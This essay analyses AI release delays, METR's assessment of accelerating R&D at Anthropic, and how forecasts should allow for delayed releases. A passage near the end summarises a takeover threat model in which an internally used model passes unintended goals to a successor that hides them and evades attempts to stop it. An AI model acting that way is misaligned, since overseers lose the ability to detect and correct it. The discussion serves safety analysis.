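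GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a release limited at first to businesses, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems. That part of the wait was a release delay. OpenAI also slowed the model's development for some weeks, which were partly a development pause and perhaps partly ordinary work on an unfinished model.

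Astra's scores rule out a general stall at OpenAI, but they don't show whether the model was released late or took longer to develop. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Thurrott reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, where its predecessor scored 78.5%. It could have reached that level in early August or on the day before its release. Scores on the same tests for a series of dated versions would show which. If the early August version scored as high as the released one, the wait was a release delay, and if scores rose through August, OpenAI was still developing the model.

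The uncertainty has little effect on the long-run trend. At 15 ECI points a year, the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its first release account for about 1 point, and even the full 18 weeks since the knowledge cutoff account for only about 5.

### When "held back" stops being an explanation

When a new release disappoints, people can claim that the real progress is hidden, and nobody without access to the companies can disprove this in general. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that even regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. McCandlish also accepts that it is hard for outsiders to judge the rate of progress, because most research happens inside the companies.

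Heavy internal use of AI doesn't prove that a company has an unreleased model either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment from unreleased models, since staff may be using a model that customers can buy. The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says companies can do more than their customers with the same model because they have much more computing power.

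An outsider can check a claim that later releases explain a slowdown by calculating how much the release lag must have grown. If the underlying rate is *R* points a year and public models gained only *G* points in a year, the lag must have grown by 1 − *G*/*R* years. On Epoch AI's figures, public models gained 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5's release, compared with 20 in the year before. If the underlying rate stayed at 20, the lag must have grown by four and a half months.

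The known dates allow about that much. When the year ended on 7 August 2026, the best public model on the index was Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's staff had been using a comparable model, an early version of Mythos, for nearly five and a half months. GPT-5 was at least one month old when it came out, because METR had received it four weeks earlier. The difference is about four and a half months, but two of those months are due to Fable 5 having been on sale since June. The other two and a half are extra waiting before release, worth roughly 4 of the missing 7.5 points. The true figure is probably lower, since GPT-5 may have existed for longer and the early version of Mythos may have been weaker than Fable 5.

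The answer also depends on the underlying rate. If the rate were 15 points a year instead of 20, the lag would have needed to grow by only two months, which is how long Fable 5 had been on sale. That would leave no shortfall to attribute to late releases.

Several findings would refute the claim that a company's progress is merely hidden. The most direct would be dated test scores showing that its unreleased models did not improve over the period in question. The claim would also fail if the company released the delayed model and outside testers, working without its safeguards, found it no better than models that were already public when the company finished it. It would fail too if the shortfall were so large, or lasted so long, that no delay consistent with the known dates could explain it. Slow progress among all its rivals, including those under no restriction, would count against the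 claim but not refute it.

People who say that a company is holding back something better should therefore name the model or ability, say when it existed, and give a date by which others should be able to see it. Buck guessed that in the spring of 2026, working inside an AI company was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. If that is roughly right for capabilities too, an outsider who hears such a claim should expect some sign of it within a few months, even if the model stays private.

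## What changed when unreleased models were counted?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal access to check whether the company was making more progress than its released models showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The published evidence included scores for three models that no customer could use.

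### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi, who quotes the report at length, lists what Anthropic provided: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of how efficiently it trained and ran its models, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so the assessment relies largely on scores that Anthropic supplied.

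METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely.

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project also judged from all the evidence that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team did not fully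 agree.

### What "1.9 times" means

The 1.9 figure compares the slopes of two lines, one through the models from before October 2025 and one through the models since. It doesn't mean that the newer models are 1.9 times as capable. The table shows what the figure implies if Anthropic's old rate was 15 points a year, the recent rate of the public frontier on Epoch's index. The last column uses the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points.

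| Multiple of the old rate | Points gained per year | Time to gain 15 points | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 6.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.8 | 42 | 4.3 months | 1.4 months |

The length of task a model can complete would grow eightfold in a year at the old rate and about 52-fold at 1.9 times that rate. The points in this example are only illustrative, because an AECI point may not equal an ECI point.

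METR also says that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. Scripps News quotes the passage in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

A single slope for the whole year can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. A rate that jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there would produce the same total gain as a rate that climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old one. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it lists them among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

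### What the three unreleased models add

Anthropic had already published its own estimates of the speed-up. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including models that Anthropic had not yet released. These are the three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

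The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8. The new models are more useful for distinguishing a lasting change of rate from a single leap at Claude Mythos Preview, since either could explain the public scores. The next table shows the points gained since October 2025 under each explanation, again assuming an old rate of 15 points a year, with a hypothetical leap of 7 points.

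| Date | Rate rises to 1.9 times the old one | Leap of 7 points in February, then the old rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 9.5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 28.5 | 22 | 6.5 |

Each score has an error of about 2 points, so the results for February and June could fit either explanation. By October the difference is more than three times the error. An analyst who had to wait until the October model went on sale would need several more months to tell the explanations apart.

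The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few models at the top of the scale, where scores are least reliable. Anthropic already had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, and the problem is probably worse for stronger models. The new scores are also consistent with a mixture of the two explanations, such as dprkay's jump followed by a steeper line. In that case, part of the past year's gain came from a jump that may not recur.

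Adding unreleased models could also create a false acceleration if an analyst dated older models by their release and new ones by the end of training. With a two-month release lag, this would fit 14 months of progress into the last 12, making the pace look 1.17 times as fast. This mistake could therefore account for only a small part of METR's figure.

### Was Anthropic's earlier pace unusually slow?

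A ratio of new to old growth can be high because the old growth was slow. METR acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration if it underweighted reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low.

Lorica reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This could be because the earlier rate was higher across all companies than at Anthropic. In the example above, Anthropic's rate rises from 15 points a year to 28.5. If the best models from all companies had been improving by 20 points a year before October 2025, 28.5 would be only 1.4 times the earlier rate, even though the current pace would be just as fast. Alternatively, other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic. In either case, 1.4 is the better guide to the field because 1.9 describes only one company.

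The lower figure, 1.4, may itself be too low. METR received internal data for this assessment only from Anthropic, so the other companies' scores presumably come mainly from released models. If those companies had begun to hold models back for longer, as OpenAI did after GPT-6 Astra, their recent progress would look slower than it was.

Catching up could also explain why Anthropic's models improved faster than before. A company that is behind can use methods that others have already shown to work, and Benjamin Todd suggested in the spring that this might explain some of the jump at Mythos. But catching up can only explain an extra gain as large as the original gap. In the example, Anthropic gained 13.5 points more in a year than it would have at its old rate. If the frontier kept rising by 15 points a year, Anthropic would have to have started almost 11 months behind for catching up to explain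 all of that. The three unreleased models are also stronger than any public one, so unless rivals had equally strong models in private, Anthropic was no longer catching up by the time it trained them.

The method of analysis matters even more than the choice of companies. According to Lorica, the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for chance variation under one method, but not for the possibility that another method would be better. At 1.1 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made about 13 months' progress in a year, which is hardly an acceleration. The benchmark scores support a substantial speed-up, but its size is uncertain, and METR's judgement that the pace has doubled is based partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

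### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure what happened to Anthropic's models on broader, vaguer ones. It gives the AECI's focus on tasks with verifiable answers as another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Epoch AI's test on public models had the same limitation, and Naam's figures for real research are a reason to take it seriously.

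The AECI could also understate progress. METR found evidence that it had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Computers can also check much of AI research, such as whether a change makes a training run faster or cheaper. Models that improve mainly at such work could speed up the development of later models even if their judgement about open-ended questions barely improved.

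### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's progress to accelerate. Compute still contributed to that progress, but if it grew fourfold every year, for example, both before and after October 2025, it would have added about the same number of points each year. Steady growth in compute helps explain the old rate, but not why it doubled.

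METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of all progress, as Lorica and Infobae both report. If Anthropic's pace of model improvement has doubled from 1 to 2, AI adds 0.8 and other causes add 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has raised the pace by two thirds, from 1.2 to 2.

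AI probably contributed less to the acceleration at the start. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and the steeper line begins about four months before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview. Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This is plausible, because a single breakthrough raises capability only once, so a permanently higher rate needs some input that keeps growing faster than before.

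But several such causes could follow one another or operate together. METR says it may have given too little weight to parts of Anthropic's research progress that had nothing to do with AI. The effect of spending is particularly hard to separate from the effect of AI, because a company that spends more on running agents both enlarges its research budget and uses its models more. Some of the gain may then come from the larger budget and would fade if spending stopped growing. METR saw figures for staff numbers, computing and spending on agents, so it could check these alternatives better than outsiders could. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers can't judge how well METR ruled them out.

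Anthropic staff describe a much larger effect. Those who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls. METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed that people can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

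Even if AI does make individuals 12 times as fast, it would not make the whole company 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of that work 12 times as fast but leaves the other half unchanged, perhaps because people are waiting for an experiment to finish. The project now takes about 54 days, with 50 for the unchanged half and about 4 for the rest. The company finishes about 1.85 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate.

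### Cotra's calculation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and works back to how much faster the researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

She treats a model's capability as the product of two things: training compute, and the efficiency with which the company uses it. Researchers improve the efficiency by finding better methods. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly growth of the two adds up. If *m* is the growth from better methods and *c* the growth from compute, total growth is *m* + *c*. Doubling the total while *c* stays the same requires methods to improve at a new rate of

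2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*

Methods must now improve three times as fast if they and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

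√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows only at its old rate, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, so research that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10 times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because people in large teams get in one another's way.

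Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the answer depends strongly on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times in finding methods would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With a weight of 0.3, it would need 10 to 39 times as much. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. But under any of these weights, researchers must have become considerably more than twice as productive if AI alone has doubled the company's overall pace.

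If AI is already driving most of the acceleration, stronger models could speed up research further. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously limit Anthropic in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. Zvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding.

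### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra summarises the threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

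In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

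The public statement was literally consistent with an estimate just below two, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from its threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

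By November, Anthropic had changed its wording, writing in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but the published figures are not conclusive. METR's 1.9 is slightly below two, and its range extends well to either side. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's is the rate over a 19-month period as a whole. If progress was faster for a sustained part of that period, Anthropic would need more than twice METR's baseline to qualify. But a doubling that the company only expects also counts under the policy, so an observed 1.9 with signs of further growth could be enough.

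### How much must readers take on trust?

METR says the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might still not have produced agreement, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Still, there is some reason to trust METR's conclusion. METR considered a clear acceleration surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So METR's staff changed their minds after seeing the evidence, which makes their conclusion more credible than if they had predicted it. But they saw data that Anthropic chose to share, and spent much of their time with Anthropic staff who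 helped them interpret it.

Responding for Anthropic, Sam McCandlish wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing their benefits and drawbacks. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dated scores for the three unreleased models and the earlier models on the same benchmarks would let outsiders repeat the central calculation without revealing how Anthropic had achieved the gains.

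## How should forecasts allow for delayed releases?

A forecast can fail even if the capability it predicted arrived on time. A forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October 2026 would have failed, although the model existed in September. A forecast that METR would publish a time horizon of 40 hours by the same date would probably have failed too, because METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks in November. Forecasts therefore need a resolution rule, which states what must happen for the forecast to count as correct and whose evidence will decide it.

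### Which date counts?

Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, has had a question since January 2020 about the first "weakly general" AI system. The early rules, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, require a single system to pass a Turing test, score 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

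AI 2027 sets milestones for models inside OpenBrain, an imaginary company. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it, compares those milestones with real events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group's later forecasts concern an "Automated Coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines by a choice that a company would make. Other forecasts depend on the time horizons that METR publishes, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

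| Forecast | Decisive words | Date that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | "publicly described in a talk, press release, paper" | First public description |
| METR's published horizons | "capability evaluations of public models" | METR's publication of a result |
| AI 2027, Agent-1 | "finishes training Agent-1, a new model under internal development" | End of training |
| Automated Coder | "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" | When the company would make that choice |

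Claude Mythos Preview was officially announced six weeks after its first internal use. A forecasting question about general release would not have resolved until a comparable model became generally available another nine weeks later.

Under the Metaculus rule, someone has to demonstrate that a system passes all four tests, or its developer has to state credibly that it can. The system doesn't have to be on sale, but a public description of it is not enough. A developer has little commercial reason to test a model on Montezuma's Revenge. The rule also requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT papers, which outsiders can't check. The question could therefore stay open for years after a capable enough system exists.

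Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median prediction of 14 October 2026 in December 2024. By July 2025 the median had moved to 2 May 2027, with the middle half of the predictions running from December 2025 to May 2030. A median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so the fact that 14 October 2026 has passed does not by itself refute the December 2024 forecast.

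Forecasts of METR's horizons also depend on when METR tests a model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR published this result on 20 November, eleven weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. A forecasting question on METR's published figures that closed in October would have missed a capability that customers already had.

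The last two rules in the table track capability most directly, but no public event marks the dates they use. Companies could report those dates afterwards, as Anthropic did for the first internal use of Mythos Preview. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. Such reports would let forecasters settle questions about internal milestones, but with some delay.

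### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project judges AI 2027 by comparing a range of quantities with the scenario's predictions. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. In early 2026 the project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Released models |
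| 80% time horizon | Corrected forecast curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace | Models that METR tested |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Products on sale |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Investors' expectations |
| AI's speed-up of research | Large enough to matter | Behind schedule | Estimates of work inside companies |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule | Estimates from incomplete data |

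A company that held back its best model could fall behind on the first three measures while its research stayed on schedule. Such delays probably had little effect on the grade for 2025, because most known release lags were short at the time.

Other problems with the measures affected the results more. The best SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points, while the scenario had predicted 13. But OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could fairly score only about 84%, so the predicted 85% was barely attainable. For time horizons, the pace was 1.04, but it was 0.66 when measured against the curve in the project's original chart, which contained an error.

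AI's effect on research got a low grade partly because the project revised its estimate of how large that effect was at the start. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up's absolute size more than its estimate of how fast the speed-up was growing. Suppose forecasters thought AI was already making research 1.3 times as fast and expected 1.5 times a year later. If the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3, the speed-up grew by as much as they predicted, but it would show no growth when measured from their starting estimate of 1.3.

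The 65% also depends on the averaging method. It is an average across categories of prediction, while averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%. The project prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

The project converts a pace into a date with a simple formula:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) / pace

AI 2027 has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027.

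In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade for the scenario to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress may explain only part of the rise, because the project also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had counted heavily against the scenario. It also began to estimate the speed-up from public and internal models separately, instead of using one number for both.

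Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's finding of acceleration at Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. That put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027, a very different result from the August grade. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The grade and the new estimate can both be right, because the grade averages many measures and the estimate covers only one, at one company. But the estimate shows how much a grade can change when forecasters get data from inside a company.

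Naam's objection that AI 2027's task lengths are over 100 times too long for real research also depends on how task length is measured. As Naam acknowledges, AI 2027 used METR's definition of task length, and its authors knew that real work could differ. A forecast of task length should therefore specify the kind of task and whose time is measured.

AI progress can also fall behind the AI 2027 scenario without having slowed. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, says the scenario was faster than the team's own median expectations. Progress could move at 65% of the scenario's pace and still be speeding up.

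### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 from Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 from Brendan Halstead and January 2030 from Eli Lifland. All three are conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". The team had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

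The August forecasts combine three methods, and a longer release lag would affect them differently. One extrapolates METR's time horizons and another the leading company's revenue, and both measures come mostly from released models. The third extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies. In its simplest form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

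If companies began holding models for four months longer before release, forecasts based on horizons and revenue would tend to give later dates even if research had not slowed. Forecasts based on uplift would not have this problem, but they depend on staff estimates, which have often been wrong. The three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the assumptions for all of them.

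In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company with such an AI would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that prediction coming true somewhat below 50%, and notes that a pause would delay the AI's arrival.

A long pause would make the forecast impossible to score. If 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody could tell whether the forecasters had been wrong about the technology or the pause had stopped it from arriving. Some prediction markets handle such cases by returning everyone's stake when a forecast's condition isn't met, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause, so they hope the condition on their own forecast,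 that no long pause happens, will not be met.

Short halts are easier to deal with, but the word "substantial" is too vague. OpenAI's published halts of two weeks and 11 days probably would not count, while a halt of a year clearly would. A forecaster could agree in advance to extend the deadline by the length of any halt that lasts up to three months, and to void the forecast if a halt lasts longer. The forecaster should also specify which companies' halts count, since one company's pause might not stop another from reaching the milestone.

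Companies may pause because progress is fast, which would lower the price in a market that refunds bets after a pause. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 50 of them the technology would produce a superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody paused. Companies pause in 40 of these fast futures, but in only 10 of the others. Only 10 of the 50 futures without a pause are fast, so the market price should be 20%, although the chance that the technology could deliver in 2027 is 50%. The AI Futures Project is forecasting technical feasibility, so a market price of 20% would not contradict a forecast of 50%.

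### From capability to release

A forecaster who wants to predict a release can estimate separately when the capability will exist and how long the public will then wait. If *D* is the deadline, then

chance of release by *D* = sum over all lags of [chance of the lag × chance that the capability exists by *D* minus the lag]

Suppose the question is whether customers will be able to use a model with some capability by 31 December 2027. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer will have it by that date. The chance is 50% for the end of September, 40% for the end of June and 30% for the end of March. The possible lags are as follows:

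| Release lag | Chance of this lag | Capability must exist by | Chance that it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 30 September | 50% | 30% |
| 6 months | 30% | 30 June | 40% | 12% |
| Held past the deadline | 10% | – | – | 0% |

There is a 60% chance that a developer has the capability by the deadline, but only a 42% chance that it is released by then. That leaves an 18% chance that the capability exists but the question resolves "no". The total chance of a "no" is 58%, so even after a "no", there is a 31% chance (18/58) that a developer already has the capability.

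The wording of a forecast question can affect its probability as much as the technology does. If developers announced every such model within a month, a Metaculus-style question about whether one had been publicly described would have about a 57% chance of resolving yes, because the capability would only need to exist by the end of November.

This calculation assumes the lag does not depend on the capability, which is doubtful for abilities that could do serious harm. Developers held back Mythos Preview and parts of GPT-6 Astra because of what those models could do. If the chance of a three-month lag falls to 20% and that of a six-month lag rises to 60%, the chance of release by the deadline drops from 42% to 34%. Anthropic's decision in November to stop general releases of new advanced models is a reason to give long lags more weight.

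If the 60% came from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, the forecaster must also allow for a pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause that delays every capability by three months. With the original lags, the chance of release if the pause happens is 0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 30%, or 33%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 33%, or about 39%. In this example, allowing for the wait before release lowers the estimate far more than allowing for a pause.

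A lag of a few months can easily change the answer to a question that closes within a year, but for distant dates all these adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about the technology. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Should developers hold models back?

Lifland argued in AI Futures Notes in the summer of 2026 that delaying public release can do harm unless developers also slow their research and internal use. Otherwise, the delay widens the gap between what companies have and what society sees. Even if the delay stays the same length, the gap grows when progress inside the company speeds up.

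His main concern is that an AI might take control, for itself or on behalf of a few people. A company first uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its makers did not intend, it could pass them on. The successor may be able to hide its goals or get around attempts to stop it by the time the company considers releasing it. In AI 2027, company and government leaders are already deferring to such a system in December 2027, long before it kills anyone. Lifland wants safety checks before internal use because checks before public release would come too late.

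He also thinks keeping strong models private has drawbacks. It gives society less time to understand and respond to what AI can do, concentrates power among fewer people, and prevents outside researchers from studying the best models or using them to make AI safer. He guesses that releasing a model only to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of public release. Lifland would have released Mythos soon after Anthropic trained it. He is also wary of laws that could delay public release, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on a frontier model's risks before they release it.

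The strongest argument for delay is that criminals or terrorists might use a released model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lifland accepts that waiting probably reduces this danger in the short term. A lasting gap could be useful if defenders got each model well before attackers did. But he doubts that companies would keep to this strategy, because it would cost them a great deal of revenue and a later jump in public capability could catch society unprepared. He thought the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models was quite low. OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for computer security, however, so the case for delay is stronger for some newer models.

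Lifland suspects that the biggest drawback of releasing a model publicly may be that rivals can use it in their own research or train their models on its output. This would speed up AI development in general and shrink the leader's advantage. He still thinks the benefits of release are probably greater, and notes that safeguards could block some uses in AI research. If he is wrong and the drawbacks are greater, holding models back would slow progress at other companies as well as delay what the public sees. Forecasters who expect longer release lags should then also expect rivals to reach new capabilities later.

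Much of Lifland's case depends on society learning what AI can do through releases. METR's November assessment offers a partial alternative, since it gave the public information about three models that nobody outside Anthropic could buy. According to Zvi, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after that assessment. Publishing such results can narrow the gap in knowledge without giving attackers or rivals access to the models, although outside researchers and defenders still can't use them.
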